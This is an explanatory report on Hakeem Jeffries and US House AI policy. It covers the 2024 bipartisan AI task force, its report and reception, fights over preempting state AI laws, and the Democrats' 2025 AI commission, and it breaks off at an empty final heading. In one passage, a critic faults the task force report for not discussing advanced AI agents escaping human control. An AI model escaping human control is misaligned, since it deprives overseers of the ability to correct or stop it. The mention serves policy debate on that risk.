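# Hakeem Jeffries on AI policy and the House Bipartisan AI Task Force

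## Who Jeffries is and how the task force was set up

Hakeem Jeffries is a Democratic congressman from Brooklyn who has led his party in the US House of Representatives since January 2023. His formal title is Minority Leader because Republicans have held more seats throughout that time, but Democrats usually call him the House Democratic Leader. In February 2024, he and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, set up the House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, whose 24 members spent the rest of the year working out what Congress should do about AI. Jeffries followed it with an all-Democratic commission in December 2025, and in September 2026 he called for AI development to slow down.

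Jeffries will probably soon have much more say over AI law. House Democrats nominated him for speaker on November 18, 2026, by 251 votes to 11 (Green, 2026, *Democrats nominate Jeffries to be House speaker, a historic first*). The full House votes on January 3, 2027 (Solender, 2026, *House Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker*). He needs 218 votes if every member takes part. *Hakeem Jeffries Speaker nomination* (Skinner and Mesa, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majority at more than 250 seats, so he could lose about thirty of his own members and still win. Seven of the eleven who opposed him gave their reasons in a joint statement, which named health insurance, immigration enforcement, money in politics and Gaza, but not AI.

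### Career

Jeffries, who is 56, grew up in Crown Heights, Brooklyn. He earned a degree in political science at Binghamton University, a master's in public policy at Georgetown and a law degree at New York University. After a year clerking for a federal judge, he practised at the New York firm Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison, and from 2004 he worked as a litigator for the television companies Viacom and CBS. He served in the New York State Assembly from 2007 to 2012 and entered the House in January 2013.

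Jeffries became chair of the House Democratic Caucus, which includes all House Democrats, in January 2019. In late 2022 its members elected him unopposed to succeed Nancy Pelosi as leader, and he became the first African American to lead a party in either chamber of Congress. Because he trained in policy and law rather than computing, the people he picked to work on AI deserve a close look.

### What a minority leader can and cannot do

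Each party's House members elect their leader by secret ballot every two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of the House Minority Leader* (2019) lists keeping the party in harmony among the aims of the job. It also lists some specific powers under House rules, such as appointing people to certain federal and congressional bodies and offering a motion to recommit, a last attempt to send a bill back to committee before the House votes on it. The rest of the job is mostly persuasion, which includes speaking for the party, setting its position on bills and rallying votes for or against them.

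Jeffries cannot decide which bills come to a vote. The majority leader does that, working with the Speaker, according to another Congressional Research Service overview. A minority leader who wants a vote on an AI bill has to persuade the majority's leaders to hold one or force it with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures, including some from the majority party. So in 2024, any AI legislation Jeffries hoped to see enacted had to be acceptable to Speaker Johnson.

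A joint task force fits that position fairly well, because the minority leader's appointees sit on it as equals. But it has less power than a standing committee. Standing committees are permanent, each with its own subjects, and most bills go through one, which holds hearings, amends the text and votes on whether to send it to the full House. The AI task force had no such role. When the two leaders announced the group, GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* reported that it would make broad recommendations and write no legislation.

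Party leaders create task forces because some problems fall under several committees' jurisdiction, as AI clearly does. Committees sometimes object. Democratic leaders set up many task forces in the years after Ronald Reagan's victory in 1980, and four committee chairmen eventually complained in public and called a meeting of their fellow chairmen about it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Use of Task Forces in the House*. Johnson and Jeffries involved the committees from the start, promising proposals "developed in consultation with committees of jurisdiction". This was tactful and probably necessary, since only those committees could turn a proposal into a bill with a chance of passing.

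### The launch in February 2024

By the start of 2024, Congress had discussed AI at length but passed very little legislation on it. The American Action Forum, a think tank, had counted 78 AI bills since 2023, according to Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* (2024). Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024) described efforts to pass AI legislation as stalled, despite a year of high-level forums. President Biden had acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on AI in October 2023.

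In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which a faked version of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's Democratic primary. The call was a deepfake, an AI-made recording of a real person saying something he never said, and it gave members of Congress a concrete example from a U.S. election. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission declared calls with AI-generated voices illegal.

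By the time the House set up its task force, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and a few colleagues from both parties had already held closed-door "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023 and were preparing their own report, according to DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* (2024). In the House, Kevin McCarthy, Johnson's predecessor as speaker, had run a bipartisan working group on AI.

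Johnson and Jeffries announced the task force on February 20, 2024. According to the release from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), it would explore how the United States could keep its lead in AI while "considering guardrails that may be appropriate". American politicians usually use "guardrails" to mean limits on AI, whether voluntary or binding. The task force would also write a report with "guiding principles, forward-looking recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals". The mandate did not commit either leader to regulation, though Jeffries's statement was firmer than Johnson's on the need for some limits.

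Each leader named twelve members, so neither party could outvote the other. On House committees, the majority normally takes more of the seats. The chair, Jay Obernolte, came from Johnson's side, and the co-chair, Ted Lieu, was one of Jeffries's appointees. Both represent California. Obernolte developed video games before he went into politics and earned a graduate degree in artificial intelligence at UCLA in 1997. In *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, Allen introduced him as the only current member of Congress with an advanced degree in the field.

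### Jeffries's twelve appointees

Lieu studied computer science, and at the launch he called himself "a recovering Computer Science major". He had led unsuccessful attempts to regulate the AI industry in 2023. In November 2026, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus for the next Congress on the same day they nominated Jeffries for speaker.

Don Beyer of Virginia had perhaps the strongest record on AI of the twelve. He was studying part-time for a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University, partly to inform his work in Congress, and had belonged to McCarthy's working group. Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Appointed To Bipartisan Task Force On Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four of his AI bills. He wrote the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, on what developers of large models should disclose. He was a lead cosponsor of the CREATE AI Act, on a national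 computing and data resource for AI researchers, and of two other bills, one on how federal agencies manage AI risk and one on AI's environmental effects. Bill Foster of Illinois also had scientific training, as a physicist.

Three of the twelve, Haley Stevens of Michigan, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon, sat on the House Science Committee. Stevens was the ranking member, or senior Democrat, on its research and technology subcommittee, and Foushee held the same post on its investigations and oversight subcommittee. *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024) includes statements from all three, which show how far each member's interests followed her district. Stevens talked about self-driving vehicles and what Michigan stood to gain. Foushee, whose district has a large research hub,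 praised its scientists and listed bias, privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation as risks to address early. Bonamici brought up the deepfake robocalls, and she was the only one of the three to raise AI's effects on jobs and on energy use.

Two appointees came to AI largely through health care. Anna Eshoo of California co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus, an informal bipartisan group, and the California Hospital Association identified her as the ranking member of the Energy and Commerce Committee's health subcommittee. Ami Bera, also of California, is a doctor. At an event described in The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025), he worried that a big health system can test an algorithm on its own patients in San Francisco without anyone knowing whether it works in a small rural hospital in Alabama. He added that a product can change so much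 after approval that a regulator's decision is out of date within a year.

Sara Jacobs, a fourth Californian, was ranking member of the Foreign Affairs subcommittee on Africa. She wanted countries of the Global South to have a voice in international AI governance, according to her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Named to Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and she was concerned about discrimination and about governments using AI against democracy. During the year she also pressed for oversight of weapons systems. Her grandfather founded the chipmaker Qualcomm, according to Raftery's (2024) local report on the appointment.

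The remaining three were Yvette Clarke and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both of New York City, and Brittany Pettersen of Colorado. Clarke had sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act for years. The bill would make companies assess the automated systems they use for important decisions about people. Ocasio-Cortez sat on the Oversight Committee, and Pettersen, then in her first term, sat on the Financial Services Committee.

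The task force's Democrats held a wide range of views on general politics. Ocasio-Cortez is the best-known member of the party's left wing, while Beyer was vice chair of the AI working group of the New Democrat Coalition, which is made up of the party's business-friendly centrists. They seem to have differed less on AI. Beyer, Bonamici, Foushee, Jacobs, Lieu and Stevens all gave statements at the launch, and each welcomed the technology and asked Congress to deal with its risks. They differed mainly over which risk to put first. None of the six proposed slowing AI down, a position Jeffries took two and a half years later.

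Bera, one of Jeffries's appointees, said in early 2025 that he wanted a regulatory framework "at the federal level as opposed to 50 different states". This showed some sympathy for a single national rule and was at least one potential source of disagreement, because federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, would become the main AI fight between the parties in the House that year. However, wanting a federal framework is very different from wanting to strike down state laws before one exists.

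### How the group worked

The task force held its first meeting behind closed doors in Johnson's office. In Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*, Obernolte said the meeting was closed so that members would feel free to ask questions that might show "a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". He planned to find out what worried the members, group those worries into broad themes and then hold one or two more formal hearings with witnesses on each.

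By his account, the first discussion covered deepfakes in elections, unfair bias and, at some length, intellectual property. Members also discussed whether federal regulation should take the form of a broad new licensing scheme for AI, which Obernolte associated with Europe, or sectoral regulation, which would give more power to the agencies that already oversee particular fields, such as medicine or finance. Johnson, who opened the meeting, told Fox News that he wanted no regulation that "stifles innovation" but sensed general agreement that some guardrails were needed.

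The task force met 25 times in 2024, in hearings and roundtables, and heard from more than 100 experts. Its 24 members served on 20 House committees between them. That breadth was useful for a subject like AI, though it also indicates roughly how many committees would later have to cooperate.

The task force's twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats had to compromise to agree on a report, and some of that shows in the drafting. Foster told FedScoop, in *House AI task force releases final report*, that earlier drafts had singled out individual bills, whereas most of the final recommendations were about "flagging issues that Congress may want to consider getting involved in". This is a noticeable retreat for a group whose mandate included policy proposals, though roughly what one would expect when either side can block a sentence it dislikes. Lieu acknowledged the difficulty when the task force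 delivered its report to Johnson and Jeffries on December 17, 2024. He referred to the members' "wide spectrum of political views" and called the document "only the first step" in the announcement, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024).

By then Donald Trump had won the presidential election, and the task force had already met his technology transition team. Obernolte said he had been surprised by how many committees AI touched. He said nearly all the policy committees would have to act, and he thought they needed "a nucleus to jumpstart that". He hoped the House would re-establish the task force as a select committee, a panel the House creates for a particular subject. Bera said members of both parties had unanimously hoped for something similar, and that they were still pressing Johnson and Jeffries for it in early 2025.

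## What the task force report recommended and what became of it

The task force report is more than 250 pages long and has 66 findings and 15 chapters, on subjects from national security to agriculture. The cover letter puts the number of recommendations at 85, but the introduction puts it at 89. The overview lists 85, so that is probably the right number.

Jeffries called the task force's report "serious, sober and substantive in nature" in his office's announcement and hoped it would inform later legislation. He did not single out any recommendation.

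### The seven principles

The task force adopted seven principles for future AI policy, which appear in ASME's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report*, a summary for mechanical engineers. Congress should:

- identify what is new about an AI issue
- promote AI innovation
- protect against AI's risks and harms
- empower government with AI
- affirm a sectoral structure of regulation
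- take an incremental approach
- keep humans at the centre of AI policy

Almost anyone in Congress could accept most of these. The sectoral and incremental principles matter more, because they count against some kinds of law.

Under sectoral regulation, for example, the Food and Drug Administration would judge software that reads medical scans, and bank regulators would examine AI used in lending. These agencies know their industries and already have legal powers over them, so Congress would mainly need to give them enough staff and technical expertise.

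The approach works less well for general-purpose models. A company can sell one model to hospitals, banks and schools, and none of the agencies overseeing those customers has clear responsibility for how the company built or tested it. Each agency deals with the model only once it is used in its field. In *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, raised a version of this problem. She called the approach "ex-post", meaning that regulators step in after a product has reached the public, and wanted safety requirements early in development.

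An incremental approach means passing narrower laws as Congress learns more, instead of one comprehensive statute. Lieu gave the main argument for it when he said of the task force's members that "we don't know what we don't know". A detailed law written in 2024 could easily have regulated the wrong things. But this approach only works if Congress keeps returning to the subject, and its record was poor. Members had introduced more than 100 AI bills that session and most did not pass, according to The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*.

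The principle about novelty helps decide when a new law is needed. Someone who uses a cloned voice to steal money has committed fraud under existing law, and Congress may only need to help the police catch him. The task force accepted that other risks were "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist", and wanted a closer look at whether current rules were enough for those.

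### Preemption of state law

The task force set out the main ways Congress can override state law but did not choose between them. Congress could write uniform national rules, bar states from acting on AI for a set period, or set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. For example, if a federal law required employers to tell job applicants when AI had screened them, a state could go further and give applicants a right to human review if the law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

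The task force saw advantages in both federal and state regulation of AI. National rules would spare companies from complying with many different laws. States can tailor laws to local needs and test ideas before the whole country adopts them, as *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) notes in its summary of the chapter. The task force recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI in different sectors.

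Readers interpreted this differently. In the responses that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, welcomed the discussion for highlighting the benefits of a single national framework. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union drew the opposite conclusion, that federal law should set minimum standards that states can add to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, wrote that the report "completely punts" on the question. He feared that other states would copy the AI law Colorado passed in May 2024, and that the resulting patchwork of state laws could make the report's other recommendations irrelevant.

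Thierer's description seems fair. A study was probably the most that both parties could accept, and it left Jeffries's party with no agreed position on preemption. However, the task force had listed a temporary ban on state action as an option several months before Republicans in Congress tried to pass one.

### Open models

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a developer who publishes them cannot take them back. The task force credited open models, whose weights are published, with helping research and innovation. It also recognised that criminals could misuse these models, that foreign adversaries could use them to catch up, and that they could worsen existing harms such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

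The task force report found limited evidence for restricting open models but did not rule out restrictions later. It also recommended evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, since using an AI model as a guide to making such a weapon would be far more dangerous than most other misuse.

The Center for AI Policy, which worked on catastrophic risks from AI, thought the task force had not taken this threat seriously. It argued that the report's discussion of these weapons rested on the assumption that AI could never coach terrorists or rogue states effectively. This may be a bit harsh, since there would be little reason to evaluate a threat that could never arise. But the task force did not commit Congress to doing anything if an evaluation went badly. Waiting for evidence is also riskier here than in most areas of policy, because the evidence might come after a model's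 weights are public.

### Deepfakes and other synthetic content

The task force defined synthetic content broadly, to include material made or changed with any audio, video or image tool. Its concerns included fraud, intimate images published without consent, copyright infringement, political interference and a general loss of trust in the media. It did not think any single measure would deal with all of these, and favoured a mixture of technical tools and public education, with a role for the people and companies that make and distribute content.

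The report's main advice to lawmakers was to address demonstrable harms and leave speculative ones alone, partly because the First Amendment protects a great deal of false or offensive speech. Venzke, whose organisation often challenges speech restrictions in court, approved of this caution.

The test is easy to apply to a faked sexual image of a real person, because the victim and the injury are obvious. It is harder to apply to elections. A robocall imitated Biden in New Hampshire, but it would be very difficult to show how many people stayed home because of it. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, wanted more specific measures against AI-generated disinformation that undermines the right to vote.

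The task force was even more cautious on intellectual property. Because so many cases were before the courts, it avoided proposing legislation on whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work. It did suggest stronger protection for people's identities, which could include their faces and voices. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty objected that the courts could take years to settle the training question while AI companies built an industry on other people's work.

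### Energy and who pays for it

Training GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, took roughly as much electricity as 4,800 homes use in a year, according to figures in the report's energy chapter. The task force was also concerned about strain on power grids, carbon emissions and equipment shortages. But it thought AI could help run the grid and design power plants more efficiently, and it cited industry figures showing that data centres provided more than 560,000 direct jobs in 2022.

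The task force's most concrete recommendation was that the customers who benefit from new power infrastructure should bear most of its cost. Utilities often spread the cost of new power lines and plants across all their customers, so households could end up paying for equipment that a data centre needs. The task force did not say how regulators should measure the benefits, which is difficult when a new line serves a data centre and also makes the supply more reliable for everyone nearby.

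### Severe risks and mandatory testing

The report's largest gap concerns the most severe risks. The Center for AI Policy noted that the word "catastrophic" appears only once, in a footnote, and that the report does not discuss advanced AI agents escaping human control. It accepted that the introduction allows for new regulatory frameworks for some threats, but found too little detail "about how or when these frameworks will be created". The group wanted a dedicated federal regulator for the most advanced AI, which would have clearly broken with the sectoral approach.

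When the task force delivered its report, Jeffries similarly called for guardrails to stop "bad actors from exploiting this transformative technology". That covers people who misuse AI, but not a system that causes serious harm without anyone intending it.

The task force wanted more research into how to evaluate AI systems and more work on common testing standards. That is useful, because a government cannot sensibly require a test nobody knows how to run. But several groups wanted Congress to go further. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, asked for mandatory assessments of a system's effects before anyone uses it, and Wiley listed regular testing among the measures she found missing. Fazlullah criticised the lack of transparency requirements.

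Not everyone faulted the report for omitting catastrophic risks from AI. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, praised the task force for rejecting "alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios" and for leaving testing largely to industry. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, thought the real existential risk was the lack of data privacy, because it leaves people open to manipulation and surveillance.

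### Reception

Kudrin and colleagues wrote that industry groups and practitioners supported the report and its development, especially its breadth and depth. One of the three authors works on government policy at Google. Think tanks that favour light regulation were mostly pleased too, though Thierer complained about preemption.

Civil rights groups raised objections but were divided. Most welcomed the chapter on civil rights, in which the task force accepted that AI systems can discriminate and recommended keeping humans involved in significant decisions. Wiley, who had spoken to the task force during the year, thanked Jeffries and Lieu for making sure its members properly considered civil rights. Hers was the only one of the fifteen responses to mention Jeffries.

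These groups wanted binding law. The ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law urged Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill against discrimination by automated systems. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, was much more critical. She found the report "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption and acceleration", with plenty on the harms of AI but few meaningful proposals to prevent them. Some technology professionals also wanted quicker action. In Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence*, Yaron Litwin, an executive at a company that makes a parental control app, asked for "faster" and "stronger" protections.

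Lieu described the report as a first step when it came out. That is a reasonable answer to some of the complaints about missing detail, but only if someone builds on the report.

### The end of the task force

The task force's work ended when it delivered the report, and the leaders did not renew it for the Congress that began in January 2025. Obernolte was unsure when the report was released whether the task force would continue, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). But he called the recommendations "a giant to-do list for future Congresses, starting with the 119th", in Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*, and he thought the task force was well equipped to lead the work.

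Within weeks, Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and his advisers favoured much lighter regulation. Some of Jeffries's appointees still remained optimistic. In June, Beyer said in Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025) that the recommendations gave Congress "a great running start", and that he hoped it would return to them later in the year.

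By December 2025, Jeffries had given up on the joint effort and launched a Democratic commission on AI. "Republicans abandoned the Bipartisan Task Force on AI," he said in the Office of Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, added that House Republicans had been "largely MIA" on AI that year.

The charge that Republicans "abandoned" the task force makes more sense against Speaker Johnson than against its Republican members. All 24 members were still listed when the task force finished its report, and its Republican chair had wanted the House to turn it into a select committee. But a joint body could not continue without the Speaker's agreement. Lofgren's claim is harder to defend, at least if she meant that Republicans were doing nothing about AI. Their leaders had spent much of 2025 trying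 to override state AI laws, against Democratic opposition.

Republicans tended to talk about AI policy as work still under way. In January 2026, Obernolte called preemption "a bipartisan issue" in a news article that the Office of Ted Lieu posted as *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026). The article described him as co-chairing the task force with Lieu, more than a year after its work had ended. Obernolte held that the federal and state governments each had a proper role, and that Congress should be the first to define those roles.

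Two months later, in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and three Republican committee chairmen promised to act on a national AI framework from the Trump administration. By then, Republican leaders had a plan for AI legislation, but it came from the White House rather than the task force, where Democrats held half the seats.

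### What happened to the recommendations

It is difficult to credit the task force with any particular law. Congress and the White House acted on several of the subjects it covered, but usually through proposals that began elsewhere.

The clearest legislation was on deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The task force wanted Congress to address this kind of demonstrable harm, but senators had introduced the bill in June 2024, six months before the report came out.

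On energy, Biden issued an executive order in January 2025 to speed up the building of AI data centres while expanding clean power. Kudrin and colleagues wrote that it "responds to many of the concerns and opportunities detailed in the report", which describes overlap more than cause. The report is unlikely to have prompted the order, because Brennan mentioned press reports of a planned order on data centres in the same week that the task force published. Trump revoked the order that July.

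Also in July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open models and called for the government to evaluate advanced systems for national security risks, including help with making weapons. This is close to what the task force had recommended. The task force's December 2024 advice to watch for evidence of harm before restricting open models was similar to the view that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had reached that summer. Venzke noted that the task force's call for a better understanding of AI's risks also echoed the agency's advice.

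The largest departure from the task force's proposals was on preemption. Its members had asked for a study, but Republican leaders moved straight to legislation. They tried to add a block on state AI rules to a large budget bill in the summer of 2025 and then to the annual defence bill, and failed both times.

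## State AI laws and the Democrats' own AI commission

States, rather than Congress, made most new American AI law in 2025. Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills, and 38 states adopted around 100 measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning House Democrats. Republican leaders tried twice that year to have Congress override such laws, and Trump then tried to do it without Congress. Jeffries voted against the budget bill that contained the first attempt, but he seems to have said almost nothing in public about overriding state AI laws until December.

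### The ten-year moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium on state AI laws on May 14, 2025, as Section 43201(c) of its part of the Republican budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states and local governments from regulating AI models and systems for ten years. Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass with a simple majority, so Republicans did not need Democratic votes. Civil rights and consumer groups still appealed to both House leaders, Johnson and Jeffries. Their May 19 letter, the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), called the moratorium's scope "sweeping".

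The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Jeffries voted no, as did every other Democrat who voted. His vote is weak evidence of his view on the moratorium, because the bill also cut taxes and Medicaid, and Democrats would have opposed it even without the moratorium.

The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on July 1. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes the vote as a clear rejection of the idea. Nearly all Republicans, who held the Senate majority, must have voted for removal. Seventeen Republican governors had written to Johnson and to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, to oppose taking away states' power to regulate AI. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, later quoted them as calling the moratorium "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned" (*Ranking Member Raskin's Opening Statement at Hearing on Federal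 Preemption*).

### The defence bill

By November 17, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt, this time in the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). Trump soon declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI.

The defence bill gave Democrats more leverage than the budget bill had, because it normally passes with votes from both parties. Opponents of preemption wanted Jeffries to use that leverage. The Progressive Caucus voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption language in the bill. In a November 26 letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), a group of lawmakers told Jeffries and the other three congressional leaders that they opposed both a moratorium in the defence bill and an executive order with the same aim. Insurance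 Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia had warned congressional leaders of "disastrous consequences".

On December 1, Jeffries avoided taking a position, saying the issue "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", according to Demand Progress' *Poll* (2025). Demand Progress, an advocacy group, was campaigning against preemption and quoted only those few words, so he may have said more. The remark could be narrowly true if the committees negotiating the defence bill had not yet asked the party leaders to settle the matter. But he had received at least one letter about it the week before, and he could have given an opinion.

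Demand Progress had also commissioned an online poll of 2,257 likely voters, in which 70 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose a preemption bill. Polls that campaigners pay for deserve some caution, but the margin among Democrats was very wide, with only 15 percent wanting their leaders to support such a bill.

The attempt failed without Jeffries having to choose. On December 2, Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Prominent Republican senators, including Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, had criticised the idea.

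### Trump's executive order

On December 11, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but Trump used this one to direct the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. He also allowed the Commerce Secretary to consider withholding federal money from states that did not comply, and directed officials to draft a federal framework for Congress to pass.

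This time Jeffries clearly opposed the order, telling The Pavlovic Today, a political news site, that Trump "doesn't have the authority to do it" and that the courts would eventually strike it down. He called for "a thoughtful approach" instead of "a my-way-or-the-highway executive order".

His prediction is probably strongest on federal grants, since Congress decides their conditions. A president can tell government lawyers to sue, and whether they win depends on the state law in question. Jeffries objected mostly to Trump acting alone, so we can't infer from his objection whether he would accept preemption if Congress passed it.

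### The argument over one national rule

The case for preemption is that an AI developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so if each state has its own requirements, the strictest state can set the rule for the whole country. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have all called for national standards instead. Trump also cited competition with China, saying it is "unified" because only President Xi has a vote.

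In January 2026, the R Street Institute and its allies made a more modest case in their *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). They asked Congress to preempt only certain AI-specific state laws, and only for a limited period while it worked out a lasting national framework. They pointed out that Congress has often used preemption to give an industry one predictable standard.

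Democrats mostly answered that no national standard existed to replace state laws. Lieu said in December 2025 that he did not oppose preemption, but that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, wanted Congress to learn from state laws rather than pass "blanket moratoriums". Third Way, a centrist group, agreed with Trump about having one federal standard, but its *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025) said the Republican proposals had "missed the mark".

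There is also a tactical reason to refuse a temporary ban. Lieu told the White House and technology companies in January that they could have AI regulation from 17 states or from Congress. That is a good argument for a federal law only while states can regulate AI. Once Congress has blocked them, companies that dislike regulation have much less reason to help pass one.

Democrats disagreed about whether a strong federal AI law should override state rules. Lieu's position implies that it could, while others wanted states to keep the power to go further. In March 2026, the four co-chairs of the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of pro-union House members, wrote to the Democrats' new AI commission, with a copy to Jeffries, urging it to take "a clear position in opposition" to preemption.

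### How the commission differs from the task force

Jeffries had announced that commission, the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, on December 9, 2025, two days before Trump signed his order. The co-chairs are Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Pallone and Zoe Lofgren are ex officio co-chairs because of their posts as senior Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

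Johnson and Jeffries had each appointed half of the task force. For the commission, Jeffries chose the leaders alone and invited every House Democrat to take part, with "key roles" for those who had served on the task force. No Republican could block the commission, which made it easier to start and keep going, but its proposals would begin with no Republican support, a serious weakness for a party in the minority. Having Pallone and Lofgren involved could help later, since a committee's senior Democrat usually becomes its chair when the party wins the House.

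The task force had to produce a report, but the announcement of the commission from the Office of Zoe Lofgren did not mention a report or a bill. It said the commission would meet throughout 2026 and build expertise "in partnership with the innovation community, relevant stakeholders and committees of jurisdiction". "Innovation community" is Jeffries's usual phrase for the people and companies developing AI, and he also mentioned them first in his own statement, before misuse by "bad actors".

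Gottheimer described a more ambitious job for the commission. It would help write the Democrats' legislative agenda on AI, educate the caucus and hold regular briefings with industry, academics and civil society groups, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Helping to write the agenda is the important task, because House Democrats had no agreed AI programme and might have a majority within about a year.

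### Criticism of the co-chairs

The commission drew criticism on its first day. *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (Shaw and Moore, 2025) reported that the co-chairs were among the House Democrats with the closest ties to large technology companies. On January 8, 2026, twelve advocacy groups made the same complaint in a letter to Jeffries, published by the Revolving Door Project (2026), which tracks corporate influence on government. The groups asked him to appoint members with "pro-consumer, pro-worker policy records".

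Their case was strongest against Gottheimer, who used to work at Microsoft. Shaw and Moore reported that he held up to tens of millions of dollars of stock in technology companies that wanted to block state AI laws, and The Nation (2025) put his Microsoft stock alone at more than $40 million. Members of Congress disclose their assets in broad ranges, so these figures are not exact, but the holding is clearly large. He had also introduced a bill with French Hill, a Republican, that would let financial firms test AI products under looser rules, which more than 60 advocacy groups had warned about. He had said that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs".

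The evidence on the others was more mixed:

- **Lofgren** had received more money from the internet industry over her career than all but one other current House Democrat, according to Shaw and Moore. The letter added that she had sided with Google against AI safety legislation in California and had family ties to the industry.
- **Lieu** had warned against regulating AI too quickly, and the letter named him with Lofgren as an opponent of important bills to restrain large technology companies. However, he had also tried to regulate the AI industry in 2023.
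- **Foushee** helped write an "innovation agenda" for the New Democrat Coalition that favoured regulating AI "incrementally", according to The American Prospect's *Democratic Voters Clamoring for AI Regulation* (2025). She had also benefited from almost $1 million of spending in her 2022 primary by a group that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried funded.

I would put more weight on the bills and public positions than on the money.

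Bankman-Fried's spending, for example, is weak evidence of how Foushee would regulate AI. Her incremental approach is stronger evidence, though the task force had adopted the same principle with support from both parties. The letter contained no complaint about Pallone, who had spoken against moratoriums when the commission began.

The co-chairs did not really answer the criticism. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), which reported on the letter, Lieu said the commission was focused on getting a federal standard through Congress. Foushee said it would try to spread AI's benefits to all Americans and cited her own record on antitrust and civil rights. Jeffries does not appear to have replied publicly.

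Supporters of lighter regulation were happier. In *A Salute to Hakeem Jeffries’ Wise AI Stand*, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, praised Jeffries for recognising AI's benefits and called his statement "a welcome tonic" after Senator Bernie Sanders's attacks on the industry. Steidler was responding to the launch announcement, before the commission had done any work.

### The split among Democrats

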